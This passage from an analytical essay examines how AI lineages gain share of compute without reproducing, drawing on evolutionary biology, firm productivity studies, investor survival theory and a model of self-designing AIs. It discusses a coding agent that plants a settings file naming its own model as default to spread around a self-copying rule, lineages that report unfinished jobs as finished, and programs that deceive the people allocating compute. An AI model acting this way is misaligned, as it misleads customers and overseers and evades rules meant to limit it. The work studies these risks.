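A coding agent could similarly leave behind a settings file that names its own model as the default. After the agent shuts down, the next person to open the project would start a copy of that model without thinking about it. This wouldn't break a rule against self-copying, because no copy started another, yet the model would become more common because of what its earlier copies did.

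The simulation is less relevant to frozen copies than its title may suggest. Papale and colleagues measured a type's success by its share of the units, which is a head count, and the environment kept producing new units. Without new units, the builders' advantage would have no effect. The result bears on a total cap, under which places open up and new copies fill them. It doesn't show that selection continues when nobody can start a copy. The arithmetic of shares is better evidence for that.

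The model also has no mutations, so no types appear beyond the two it starts with. It can therefore explain why builders became common but not how the ability to build arose. Papale and colleagues acknowledge this and propose models with new variation as the next step.

### Can selection on share build anything new?

Godfrey-Smith has called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", in a passage that Hermida and Okasha (2025) quote and partly dispute in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*. If nothing multiplies, a type's share of the population can grow only because others disappear, and the population shrinks towards zero. Such selection can sort what already exists, but it has little chance of producing an eye or a wing, which takes a long series of small improvements, each added to the last.

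Doolittle explains why reproduction helps a series of useful mutations build up. Bacteria can evolve resistance to stronger and stronger doses of an antibiotic, but a mutant that survives the first dose must multiply before the next useful mutation is likely to appear in one of its descendants. Hermida and Okasha accept selection by survival alone as natural selection. They think it can explain why a trait spreads or lasts, but agree that it can't explain how the trait arose.

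Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares mere sorting to pouring gravel through finer and finer sieves. Only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but no stone has changed. The twenty frozen lineages in the earlier example are likewise sorted but unchanged.

If AI systems never changed after release, Godfrey-Smith's objection would apply to them in full. Selection on resource share could still do harm, since a lineage that already misreports could take over a market, but it couldn't make any lineage better at misreporting.

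Most AI systems do change, though, and Arthur argues that a single persisting thing can build up complex adaptations without reproducing. His illustration, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, which someone is trying to set to a line from *Hamlet*. At one try a second, this takes about 10²⁵ years if every try starts afresh, but about ten minutes at most if each wheel stays put once it lands on the right letter. A larger population is a poor substitute for keeping the gains, since a billion locks with a billion fresh tries each could be expected to find a phrase of only about 12 letters.

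Arthur gives three conditions for this to work in a single entity:

- Its features vary at random over time.
- Some states last longer than others.
- The variation is slow enough that it doesn't destroy earlier gains faster than new ones accumulate.

He thinks Pando meets all three. New trunks come up in varying places, some places suit them better, and a new trunk can't be more than 30 or 40 metres from an older one. If trunks could appear anywhere, a good patch of soil would fill up only by luck. He makes the same case for a neural network in training. Its parameters change, they change less when they give good answers than when they give bad ones, and each change is kept small. The first condition fits neural networks loosely, because training computes which way to move each parameter and only the choice of training examples is random. Still, a single network can clearly acquire complicated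 abilities this way, while the head count stays at one.

Hermida and Okasha would not call this Darwinian. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which every child in a class is good at music. This could be because each child had years of lessons or because the school admits only children who pass a music exam. The exam explains why the class contains these children and not others, which is the kind of explanation natural selection gives. The lessons explain how each child changed, and the same kind of explanation applies to Arthur's lock and a network in training.

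The distinction between training and selection is sound, but AI lineages undergo both. Developers retrain a model on customers' ratings, and customers then move their business to the models they rate highly. In the Price equation, the first effect belongs to the transmission term and the second to the selection term, but a false report harms the customer equally whichever effect produced it. Godfrey-Smith's objection limits only what selection can do alone, so it gives little reassurance when the same customers drive both selection and training.

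More compute gives software more chances to find improvements, much as reproduction does for bacteria. Suppose A and B each spend a tenth of their chips on testing changes to their own prompts, and one test occupies one chip for an hour. When A has 1,620 chips and B has 380, A runs 162 tests an hour and B runs 38. If a developer finds a better prompt, he can install it in all 100 copies the same afternoon and start the next tests from there, so Doolittle's replenishment requires no births. A therefore has more than four times as many chances to find the next improvement, with no more copies than B.

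### Does more power mean more fitness?

Van Valen estimated that modern humans and a species of palm both turn about 2 per cent of the energy they take in into growth and reproduction, and he described the fitness of the two species as similar. He didn't believe that an elephant is fitter than a mouse, though this seems to follow if fitness is control of energy.

In 2018 the ecologists James Brown, Charles Hall and Richard Sibly proposed the *equal fitness paradigm*, which holds that species that have lived alongside each other for millions of years must be about equally fit, or some would have displaced the rest. They explained this equality by a trade-off between productivity and lifespan. A large animal produces less new tissue per gram of its body each day than a small one, but it lives longer. With the usual scaling, an animal 10,000 times heavier produces a tenth as much per gram each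 day and has a generation ten times as long, so over a generation each gram of either animal passes on about the same energy to offspring. Brown and other colleagues restated the case in 2024.

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, the biologist Richard Grosberg and colleagues took the other side in PNAS in 2025. Vermeij has argued for decades that organisms win contests over resources through power, the rate at which they take in and use energy, and that the most powerful competitors set the conditions in which the rest must live.

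The two positions are easier to reconcile if fitness is distinguished from influence. An elephant can flatten the trees that a thousand mice live in, yet mice may outlast elephants. The equal fitness argument allows powerful organisms to shape the surroundings of others, but doing so does not guarantee them a growing share of the world's energy. Likewise, a lineage of AI agents that uses more compute per copy is fitter only if it turns that compute into a growing share of resources.

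The cancellation that Brown, Hall and Sibly describe also has no known counterpart in AI. Larger animals have slower production, but developers can give a copy ten times as many chips in an afternoon without changing how fast it ages. The biologists' principle is about species that have already survived together for a very long time. Two AI lineages that began competing last year may be very unequal, and any equality would come only after the less fit lineages have died out.

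### Choosing a measure by its purpose

Predicting which traits will shape events requires weighting each lineage by how much it does. Compute is usually a better guide to that than the number of copies, because a copy can be almost any size. Compute also helps predict future growth, since a lineage with more chips can run more tests and serve more customers, which brings it more chips. But compute is only a proxy for work. If lineages A and B have equal compute but A's software runs ten times as fast, A does 91 per cent of their combined work, and the chance that a customer meets a misreporting agent depends on work. The Price equation leaves the choice of weights open, so it is sensible to weight lineages by the activity that causes the harm, such as jobs done, loans approved or patients advised.

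These cases come out differently depending on the measure:

| Case | By head count | By compute | By influence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have 100 copies each; A has 1,620 chips and B has 380 | Equal | A has 81% | A has more, if work follows chips |
| One system on 1,000 chips; 1,000 small copies on one chip each | 1 to 1,000 | Equal | Depends on whether the task can be divided |
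| B's developers retrain it to misreport as A does | No change | No change | Misreporting spreads |
| One lineage fills a third of a data centre with videos nobody watches | Depends on the set-up | 33% | Almost none |

The third row is the hardest case for both measures, because the trait spreads without any lineage gaining on another. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, are a parallel in nature. A prion makes an existing protein of the same kind take on the prion's shape. It adds no protein and passes on only its shape, and Godfrey-Smith doubts that this counts as reproduction. Detecting such a change requires measuring the trait itself in each lineage at regular intervals.

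A model can also have a large influence with few copies and little compute. Suppose a firm runs 100 copies of A, 100 of B and one copy of a small model, C, which uses 20 of the firm's 2,000 chips and approves every purchase order. If C favours one supplier, the bias affects every order, though C accounts for 0.5 per cent of the copies and 1 per cent of the compute. If the firm then gives C's job to A, A gains control of all purchasing, while the allocation of chips barely changes.

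When agents vote, a lineage's influence depends on its head count, since each copy has a vote, but is not proportional to it. Suppose 100 agents decide by majority, so that 51 votes win, and copies of one lineage always vote together. Lineage A has 49 copies, B has 49 and C has two. No lineage can win alone and any two can win together, so C is exactly as powerful as A. If A gains two copies from B, it has 51 votes and the others have no power.

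Counting minds that may matter morally is a separate task from measuring fitness. Whether any AI system has experiences is unsettled, but if some do, their number matters in a way it never did for Van Valen's grass. Suppose one data centre runs a million simple companions on 100 chips and a single research system on 9,900. The research system has 99 per cent of the compute and is very likely the one to watch for effects on the world. But if each companion can suffer, nearly all of the possible suffering is among the companions, which use the other 1 per cent. How a lineage divides its compute among individuals, which Van Valen treated as secondary, then becomes the main question.

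Head count isn't quite right for this purpose either. A copy that runs ten times as fast might experience ten times as much in a day, in which case we should add up experienced time instead. Compute would still be a poor substitute, because a badly written program can use ten times as much without producing more experience. An owner who merges two copies into one of twice the size leaves the lineage's share unchanged but may halve the number of minds. Selection on share is unaffected by that change, so a lineage's success is no evidence that its members are doing well.

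A measure used to enforce a rule should be easy for an inspector to check and hard for an owner to evade. Copies are easy to merge, and a limit on their number encourages owners to merge them. Chips are harder to redefine because they are physical objects that someone has to buy and power. But an inspector can count A's copies by looking only at A, whereas calculating A's share of compute requires knowing everyone's compute. The share can also change without any action by A. If A has 1,000 of 2,000 chips and a rival leaves the market with its 500 chips, A's share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A rule forbidding shares above 60 per cent would then put A in breach, while a limit on the number of chips would not.

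## How strong is selection on share among firms and investors?

Lineage A's 5 per cent growth advantage over B was an assumption, and nothing so far has shown how large such advantages tend to be. Firms and investors are the best place to look for real numbers, because both gain and lose share without reproducing. A steelmaker can double its sales without founding a second company, and an investor can end up with most of the money in a market without creating other investors. Economists have studied this kind of selection since at least 1950.

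### Profit in place of offspring

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed natural selection as an alternative to the usual assumption that firms maximise profits. He argued that nobody can maximise profits under uncertainty, since every decision has a range of possible outcomes. But firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. An economist can therefore predict which kinds of firm will become common without knowing what any manager thinks. In Alchian's comparison with biology, imitation of successful firms corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He wrote mostly about survival, but added that firms better suited to new conditions will "grow relative to other firms" and become the usual type.

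Luck can also be mistaken for fitness. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the loser again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and their leaders might seem very skilful. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise have survived by luck, and Alchian thought nobody could tell without knowing how many firms had started.

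Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned the idea into a model of growth in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Firms in the model expand by reinvesting their profits, so more profitable firms gain capacity and market share. Blume and Easley explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that prices in this model are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. One way of running a firm is therefore always best, and the firms that use it eventually dominate. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that when prices change, the ranking of firms by profitability can shift as capital moves between them, so inefficient firms sometimes drive out efficient ones.

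Later models in this tradition track market share directly. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015), a firm's share changes in proportion to its present share and to some function of how far its productivity is above or below the industry average. This is the replicator equation with productivity in place of fitness. *Levels of structural change* (2020), a study of China's growth from 1998 to 2014, notes that fitness in this equation could also stand for a firm's capabilities or its existing market share. Which measure to use is an important empirical question.

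### Splitting up productivity growth

An industry's productivity, measured as output per worker, can rise in three ways:

- Surviving firms improve (the *within* effect).
- Share moves from less productive survivors to more productive ones (the *between* effect).
- New firms enter and old ones close.

The second is selection on share alone, and the third is closer to birth and death. To see how economists separate the first two, suppose an industry has two firms, each with half of the workers. One firm's output per worker rises from $120,000 to $126,000, and its share of workers rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The other's output per worker rises from $80,000 to $84,000, and its share falls to 45 per cent. The industry's average output per worker rises from $100,000 to $107,100.

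Dosi and colleagues calculate the within effect by multiplying each firm's improvement by its average share over the two dates. Here that gives 0.525 × $6,000 + 0.475 × $4,000, or $5,050. For the between effect, they multiply each firm's change in share by its average productivity, which gives 0.05 × $123,000 − 0.05 × $82,000, or $2,050. The two effects add up to $7,100, and selection on share accounts for 29 per cent of the total.

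The between effect is the covariance term of the Price equation, and the within effect is the transmission term. The only difference is that the Price equation uses each firm's productivity at the start, which would give $2,000 for selection and $5,100 for transmission. (Economists also speak of a "covariance" in these calculations, but they mean the small extra amount, $100 here, that arises when a firm improves and gains share at the same time. Dosi and colleagues split it equally between the two effects.)

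### What company accounts show

Dosi and colleagues did this calculation for 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US, using accounts from 2000 to 2007 (2001 to 2007 for Germany). They then asked how much of the variation in firms' sales growth productivity could explain. For the median industry in each country they found:

| | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
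| Productivity growth due to shifts between surviving firms | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
| Variation in sales growth that productivity explains | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Variation that productivity and other lasting differences between firms explain together | 41% | 65% | 40% | 52% |

In the first row, the remaining growth came from changes within firms. If output per worker rose by 20 per cent in a typical French industry, shifts of share contributed about two points and improvement within firms about 18. The negative figure for Germany means that workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. The effect of these shifts varies a lot between industries, and can differ between countries for the same industry. In textiles, shifts between firms contributed 57 per cent of productivity growth in France but had a negative effect in the other three countries.

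These shares are based on the number of workers, which may hide some selection. A firm that wins customers by using fewer workers can lose share on this measure while its sales grow. The second row uses sales instead, and there productivity explains more of the variation, though still less than a fifth. Dosi and colleagues expect any bias to exaggerate the role of productivity. For example, research spending may raise both productivity and sales, and their data didn't allow them to separate its effect.

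This estimate is higher than that of *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), a study of French and Italian firms, which found that productivity explained only 3 to 5 per cent of growth. Its method left out lasting differences in productivity between firms. The study also found that more efficient firms earned persistently higher profits but hardly grew any faster. So an advantage can bring in money year after year without increasing a firm's share, much as lineage A's lead shrinks if its owner keeps the proceeds.

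In the 2015 study, almost all of productivity's effect on growth came from changes in productivity rather than its level, and this distinction matters most for A and B. A firm that became 10 per cent more productive in a year could expect its sales to grow about two percentage points faster that year, while one that had been 10 per cent more productive all along could expect almost no extra growth. Firms with very different productivity therefore coexist. In the UK, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as one the same distance below.

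Diminishing returns would produce roughly this pattern, as in the square-root example, where A's share rose a little and then levelled off. Under diminishing returns, a firm's share grows when its advantage grows, and a constant advantage only maintains that share. If the same holds for AI, A's gains from misreporting would come mostly soon after the misreporting starts.

Dosi and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that most industries are really several markets. Fiat's small cars don't compete with Ferraris, so comparing the two firms' productivity does little to predict which will grow. But if Fiat improves, it gains on other makers of small cars. Testing this would require data on individual products. Dosi and colleagues also mention that some firms settle for a satisfactory profit or can't finance expansion.

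Given the last row of the table, selection could still be strong on something other than productivity. Firms' growth rates differ widely, with a standard deviation of around 20 per cent in France and 40 per cent in the UK, so shares move a good deal. Lasting differences between firms in things other than productivity explain more of this movement than productivity does. Some of that is probably luck, since the data cover at most eight years, but some may be reputation, salesmanship or other traits that the accounts don't record. For AI lineages, a persuasive way of reporting unfinished work would be one such trait.

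Selection seems to be a little stronger among small firms. In 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones, shifts in share made up a larger part of productivity growth among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger firms. Selection isn't noticeably stronger in the UK and US than in France and Germany, although one might expect it to be because the UK and US economies are less regulated.

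Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) studied new American firms in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* and again found that growth followed changes in relative productivity. Selection was stronger in services, in low-technology sectors and in sectors where sales were less concentrated. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but more profitable firms were not, and productivity and profitability together explained only a modest part of which firms closed.

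About half of new firms close within five years, according to research that the 2015 study reviews. But estimates of how much entry and exit add to productivity range from small, in the US and Israel, to sizeable, in Canada. A failed firm's customers go to its rivals or to a newcomer, which needn't resemble any successful firm, but in the simulated market of twenty language-model agents, a rewritten copy of a profitable agent always replaced the bankrupt one.

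### Betting on a coin

Theory predicts who gains share more precisely for investors than for firms. The economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that people who forecast share prices better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would have a growing influence on the price. Blume and Easley (2006) work through a simple case of this argument in *The Market Organism*.

Suppose two investors bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One correctly thinks that heads has a 50 per cent chance, and the other thinks 60. Each has $100 and divides it between heads and tails according to their beliefs. The accurate investor puts $50 on each side, and the mistaken one puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. They then split the $200 in proportion to their bets on the side that came up.

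If the coin lands heads, the mistaken investor gets 60/110 of the money, or $109, and the accurate one gets $91. If it lands tails, the accurate investor gets 50/90, or $111, and the mistaken one gets $89. The accurate investor gains slightly more on tails than they lose on heads, so after one of each their wealth has grown by a factor of 50/60 × 50/40, or 1.042, relative to the other's. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the accurate investor has 7.7 times as much as the mistaken one, or 88 per cent of the money.

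A security that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents at the start, the average of the two investors' beliefs weighted by their wealth. The price approaches the correct 50 cents as the accurate investor gets richer. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares follow exactly the rule a statistician would use to update the probabilities of two competing theories, even if no investor learns anything.

### The survival index

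Real investors also spend some of their money. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, β, the weight someone gives to satisfaction one period from now compared with satisfaction today. A factor of 0.99 means that next period counts 99 per cent as much as this one. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, the best plan is to spend a fraction 1 − β of wealth each period and invest the rest, so more patient investors reinvest more.

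Patience and accuracy combine into one number, the *survival index*:

index = ln β − *D*

- ln β is the natural logarithm of the discount factor. It is zero for someone who values the future as much as the present, and lower for anyone less patient.
- *D* measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of its true probability divided by the probability the investor gives it, multiply by the true probability, and add up the results. *D* is zero if the beliefs are correct.

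For the investor who gives heads a 60 per cent chance, *D* is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. An investor's spending eventually falls towards zero if another investor has a higher index.

| Discount factor | Belief about heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | −0.0101 |
| 0.99 | 55% | −0.0151 |
| 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.0305 |

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves the general theorem for *complete* markets, in which investors can bet on every possible outcome. In these markets, discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives, and attitudes to risk make no difference. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) had already shown that if everyone is equally patient and some investors forecast correctly, only those investors survive.

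The effect of patience is easiest to see when beliefs are equal. Suppose that two investors agree about every risk, spend the same amount at the start, and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98. The ratio of the patient investor's spending to the other's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1 per cent, each period. After 100 periods the patient investor spends 2.76 times as much as the other, and their share of total spending has risen from 50 to about 73 per cent. It reaches 90 per cent after 216 periods. The patient investor's share of wealth is always larger than their share of spending, because they spend 1 per cent of their wealth each period while the other spends 2 per cent. Their share of wealth starts at two-thirds and reaches 85 per cent after 100 periods.

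Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. In the table, the patient investor who gives heads a 55 per cent chance has a higher index than the accurate but less patient one. If they are the only two investors in the market, the mistaken one eventually owns nearly everything, and the price of a bet on heads settles at the wrong value of 55 cents. Luck can outweigh this advantage for a long time, and after 100 tosses the mistaken investor has gained on the other in only about seven cases out of ten.

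### When accurate investors lose

In incomplete markets, where investors can't bet on everything, accuracy and patience no longer guarantee survival. Blume and Easley describe how over-optimistic investors can push the price of an asset so high that sensible investors reasonably choose to spend their money now, which shrinks their share of wealth.

An optimist can also gain share by saving more. Suppose the only investment is a fund that returns 5 per cent a year. A realist expects 5 per cent, and an optimist expects 7 per cent. If both have a discount factor β of 0.95 and their satisfaction grows with the square root of spending, each will choose to save a fraction of wealth equal to β² times the growth factor they expect (1.05 or 1.07). The realist therefore saves 94.8 per cent of his wealth each year, and the optimist saves 96.6 per cent of hers. Both earn the same actual return, but if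 they start with equal wealth, the optimist holds 87 per cent of the total after 100 years.

In a complete market, the realist could offer the optimist a bet that pays her if the fund returns 7 per cent. She would take the bet and lose it every year. This problem doesn't arise for people with logarithmic utility, because the fraction they save doesn't depend on the return they expect. According to Blume and Easley's survey, Sandroni noted that they are favoured even in incomplete markets if their forecasts are right.

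Blume and Easley assume that total resources stay within fixed limits, and they warn that their conclusions may fail if the total grows too quickly. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models a growing economy in which investors disagree about the rate of growth. In this model, the survival index also depends on risk aversion, and a slight difference in preferences can be enough for an investor with wrong beliefs to take over. Since the supply of chips is growing, Yan's model is probably closer to AI lineages' situation.

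Yan also found that selection is extremely slow when the model uses realistic numbers. The coin example helps show why. An investor who thinks heads has a 55 per cent chance, and who is as patient as an accurate rival, typically takes about 220 tosses to fall from half of the wealth to a quarter. That is more than two centuries if they can bet only once a year.

### Savers, forecasters and copiers

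Selection on share favors traits other than a tendency to make copies. Suppose a lineage spends a tenth of its income on starting extra copies that do no useful work. Its descendants will fill every free place, so it succeeds by head count. But if the measure is share of compute or money, the lineage is like an investor who spends a tenth of his income on consumption, and a thriftier rival will gradually overtake it.

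Attitudes to losses can differ as well. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and pays even money. Someone who bets everything on heads makes an average profit of 20 per cent per toss, but has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after ten tosses. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if the bettor stakes a fifth of it on each toss, which is the bet given by the Kelly rule. A lineage that can replace lost copies may do well if each copy takes the bolder gamble with its own small budget, because the winners can replace the losers. A lineage that holds all its resources in one pot and can't restart has to be more careful.

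Firms' owners face a similar choice when they decide how much of the earnings to take out as dividends. In work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, described in Blume and Easley's survey, owners who want the most valuable stream of dividends never leave more than a certain amount in the firm. If that limit is $10 million and a bad month costs $1 million, ten bad months in a row will bankrupt the firm, however well it did before, and such a run will eventually come. Owners who leave more money in the firm earn less on average, but their firm is more likely to last.

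Blume and Easley find that, other things being equal, complete markets also favour investors who update their beliefs correctly and, among those, the ones with fewer unknowns to estimate. These investors learn the truth sooner and never lose their lead over slower learners.

Selection among investors favors accuracy in the beliefs they bet on, regardless of what they tell other people, so it does not discourage misreporting. Lineage A can know exactly which jobs it has left unfinished and still report them as finished.

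Honest reporting would be profitable if customers could make contracts that depended on it, such as a guarantee against false reports. Suppose lineages A and B each leave 20 per cent of their jobs unfinished. A reports half of those as finished, so 10 per cent of its jobs come with a false report, compared with 2 per cent of B's. A guarantee that pays the customer $100 for every false report would cost A an average of $10 a job and B $2, so B could charge less. No such contract exists in the data centre, so the market for reliable reports is what economists call incomplete.

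### From firms to AI lineages

If the figures for firms applied directly to AI, A's assumed lead would look generous. A firm's sales grew about two percentage points faster in a year when its productivity rose by an extra 10 per cent. At that rate, A would have to improve by about 25 per cent more than B every year to keep growing 5 per cent a year faster. That margin would be huge for a steelmaker but is much more plausible for AI developers, who can sometimes improve a model by that much with one new version.

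There are reasons to expect stronger selection among AI lineages than among firms. Much of a firm's productivity depends on the knowledge and habits of its staff, and a growing firm has to recruit people who lack them. Dosi and colleagues mention that firms may also lose efficiency while they grow because expansion is difficult to manage, which is known as the Penrose effect. An AI lineage that gets another 500 chips can run exactly the same model on them the same day, so its traits stay the same as its share grows. The replicator equation assumes this constancy, which is rare among firms.

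AI lineages may also reinvest faster. Dosi and colleagues measured growth from one year to the next, but a data centre can reallocate its chips every hour. If the coin were flipped once an hour, the investor who gave heads a 55 per cent chance would lose half his share in about nine days. So Yan's finding that selection is slow may not apply to agents that trade with each other all day.

The patience that counts in a lineage's survival index is that of whoever decides how much to take out, which for most lineages is the owner. A lineage that nobody took profits from would have the same advantage as an extremely patient investor. Suppose such a lineage starts with 1 per cent of the resources in a market, while owners of the rest take out a tenth of their resources every quarter. If everyone earns the same return on what stays in, the lineage that pays out nothing holds half of all resources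 after 44 quarters, or 11 years, without needing a better product or extra copies. Diminishing returns would slow it down, as they slow firms.

Other features of AI suggest that selection on share is weak. Developers retrain their models often, and rivals quickly copy methods that work. Zhang also includes imitation, along with flows of capital, among the ways a successful trading behaviour spreads. If AI resembles manufacturing in this respect, most of the change in the average lineage's traits will come from changes within lineages, and perhaps a tenth from shifts of compute between them. That tenth could still matter if the changes within lineages roughly cancel out while the shifts keep pushing in one direction.

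The strength of selection on share may depend most on the number of separate markets. If Dosi and colleagues are right that a firm's productivity lead matters only against its direct competitors, the size of the market limits how much share a lead can win. A general-purpose model can write code, answer customers' emails and book freight, so an improvement to it counts in all those markets at once. Ferrari could not start competing with Fiat in small cars overnight, but a coding lineage can start answering emails as soon as somebody changes its prompt.

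## Does it change anything that people decide which AI gets the compute?

The data centre's human owner moves chips to lineage A because A earns more, and could move them back at any time. Nobody has that power over the bacteria in Lenski's flasks. Critics of the evolutionary worry about AI think this difference matters a great deal.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide how much compute the successors get.

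### A tree of programs

One generation of Harris's model has three steps:

- Each program proposes successors. *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* proposes program *n*. It depends on the code of *m*, so people have no say in it.
- People choose a fitness *f*ₘ for each program, which is the compute they give to its descendants for each unit the program has now.
- Program *n* receives *y*ₙ′ = Σ *Q*ₙₘ*f*ₘ*y*ₘ, where *y*ₘ is the compute of program *m* and the sum runs over all programs.

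Suppose a program has 100 chips and a fitness of 1.2, and proposes successor X 70 per cent of the time and Y 30 per cent. Its descendants get 120 chips, 84 for X and 36 for Y. Each program's share is its compute divided by the total.

Harris assumes that no design ever recurs, so the programs form a tree that only grows outwards. The tree has plenty of room to grow, since the number of different programs that fit in a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

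Rewarding good programs doesn't guarantee that programs improve, because people can choose only among the designs they are offered. If every program proposes a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever.

The long-run outcome depends on what Harris calls the *lineage exponent*. If a program starts with one chip and its descendants hold *Z*(*s*) chips after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that *Z*(*s*) to the power 1/*s* approaches as *s* grows. This is the average factor by which the lineage's compute multiplies per generation.

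The average is geometric, so variation between generations lowers it. Suppose the average fitness of lineage A's descendants alternates between 1.5 and 0.6 from one generation to the next, while B's is always 1. A's ordinary average is 1.05, but its compute changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, every two generations. Its exponent is about 0.95, and if A and B start with equal compute, A has 37 per cent of the total after ten generations. Differences among descendants within one generation don't lower the exponent in this way, because their chips add up.

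A program that people favour today can also have a low exponent. If A earns 1.2 in this generation but its successors are poor designers and earn 0.9 from then on, A leads B for two generations and has fallen behind by the third. (Some viruses show a related effect, in which a type with lower fitness wins because its mutants are nearly as good as it is.)

A lineage whose exponent is higher than that of all the others together eventually takes over. If the exponents are equal, small differences in fitness can still decide the outcome. For example, a lineage with a constant fitness of 1 drives out one whose fitness is *t*/(*t* + 1) in generation *t*, although both exponents are 1.

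### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of proposing a *locked* copy of itself. A locked copy from then on produces only further copies with the same fitness.

Suppose η is a tenth, and a program with a fitness of 1.2 appears. A tenth of the compute goes to locked copies, and the rest goes to botched successors whose fitness falls back to 1. The locked copies' compute grows 20 per cent faster, so they have about half of the compute after 12 generations and 91 per cent after 25. They keep the good design available while other programs search for a better one.

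Under a weaker condition, where every program has a one-in-ten chance of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee only that the long-run growth factor stays above a tenth of the maximum. If the maximum is 1.2, that lower bound is 0.12, and average fitness may keep rising and falling forever.

The upper limit on fitness also matters because, without it, nearly nine-tenths of the compute can belong to worthless programs at any time, even if every program locks a tenth of its successors. This happens if each new best program is so much fitter than the last that it outweighs everything the older locked copies preserved, while most of its own successors are worthless.

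None of this requires the number of copies to grow. Harris at one point describes fitness as a program's number of descendants, but in the equations fitness is compute, and only shares matter. Suppose a quota holds each lineage at 100 copies. If the owner replaces every copy each month with a successor that the copy designed, and divides the chips according to results, every step of the model can still happen. The locked copies take up some of the 100 places.

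The equations leave out luck, which matters more under a tight quota. If each place has a one-in-ten chance of holding a locked copy, a generation with 100 places almost always has at least one, but a generation with a single place has none nine times out of ten. A lineage could therefore lose its best design, though developers can easily prevent that by keeping the file. If a rule froze the copies completely, the equations would have nothing to describe unless developers kept retraining the copies where they ran.

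### Deceiving the allocator

Harris then splits fitness into a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving the people who evaluate the program:

*f* = *f*(capability) + *f*(deception)

He assumes that a program can have any amount of capability and any amount of deception, and that deceptive programs are as good as honest ones at designing capable successors. Under the same two conditions as before, total fitness rises to its maximum. Because total fitness is the sum of capability and deception, it reaches its maximum only when both do, so evolution pushes both to their limits.

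How long this takes depends on the size of the reward and how often people reallocate compute. Suppose an honest program and a deceptive one are equally capable, and deception raises the growth factor from 1 to 1.02. If the deceptive program starts with 1 per cent of the compute, it has half after 232 generations. That is about 19 years if people reallocate compute monthly, but less than eight months if they do it daily.

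This result depends heavily on the two parts being independent. If deceiving evaluators takes effort that a program would otherwise spend on the work, the most successful program may be an honest one. But if clever programs are better at both, selection for capability alone could also favour deception. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, mergers of code, and people's responses to what the programs do, though a real owner who learned of A's false reports would presumably react.

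Harris tentatively advises allocating compute by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. Systems may still exploit flaws in the test, but they would gain nothing from misleading a person. In the data centre, a program that checked whether each job was finished would remove A's advantage. It would work for code that either runs or doesn't, but much less well for legal advice.

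Allocating compute perfectly by fitness may still be unsafe. Harris shows that expected usefulness settles at its level for maximum fitness, provided that usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, that guarantee fails, because even a tiny remaining share of bad programs could cause such harm.

### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* replies to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI selfish. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but think these are too weak to predict selfishness, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. In their view, Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions but concludes that AI will be selfish by switching to a narrower meaning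 of natural selection, in which nobody is choosing.

A population is called *domesticated* if people control its reproduction and *feral* if it has escaped that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Domesticated doesn't mean safe, as the American Bully XL shows, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. An army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

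Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's distinction between typical and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. Typical cases involve small random variations, inheritance from a few parents, and selection without foresight, whereas AI developers make large deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rivals. Boudry and Friederich also count growth without clear reproduction as marginal, as when one empire expands faster than another. Selection on compute among a fixed number of AI copies is therefore marginal in two ways, since the lineages grow without reproducing and people choose which ones grow.

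But marginal selection can still be strong. People turned wolves into dogs, and Belyaev made foxes tame by deliberately breeding them. The classification implies that foresight can change which traits win, but it doesn't imply anything about how quickly they win.

Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition needn't favour dangerous products either. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich attribute such results to regulation, liability laws, and customers who care about safety.

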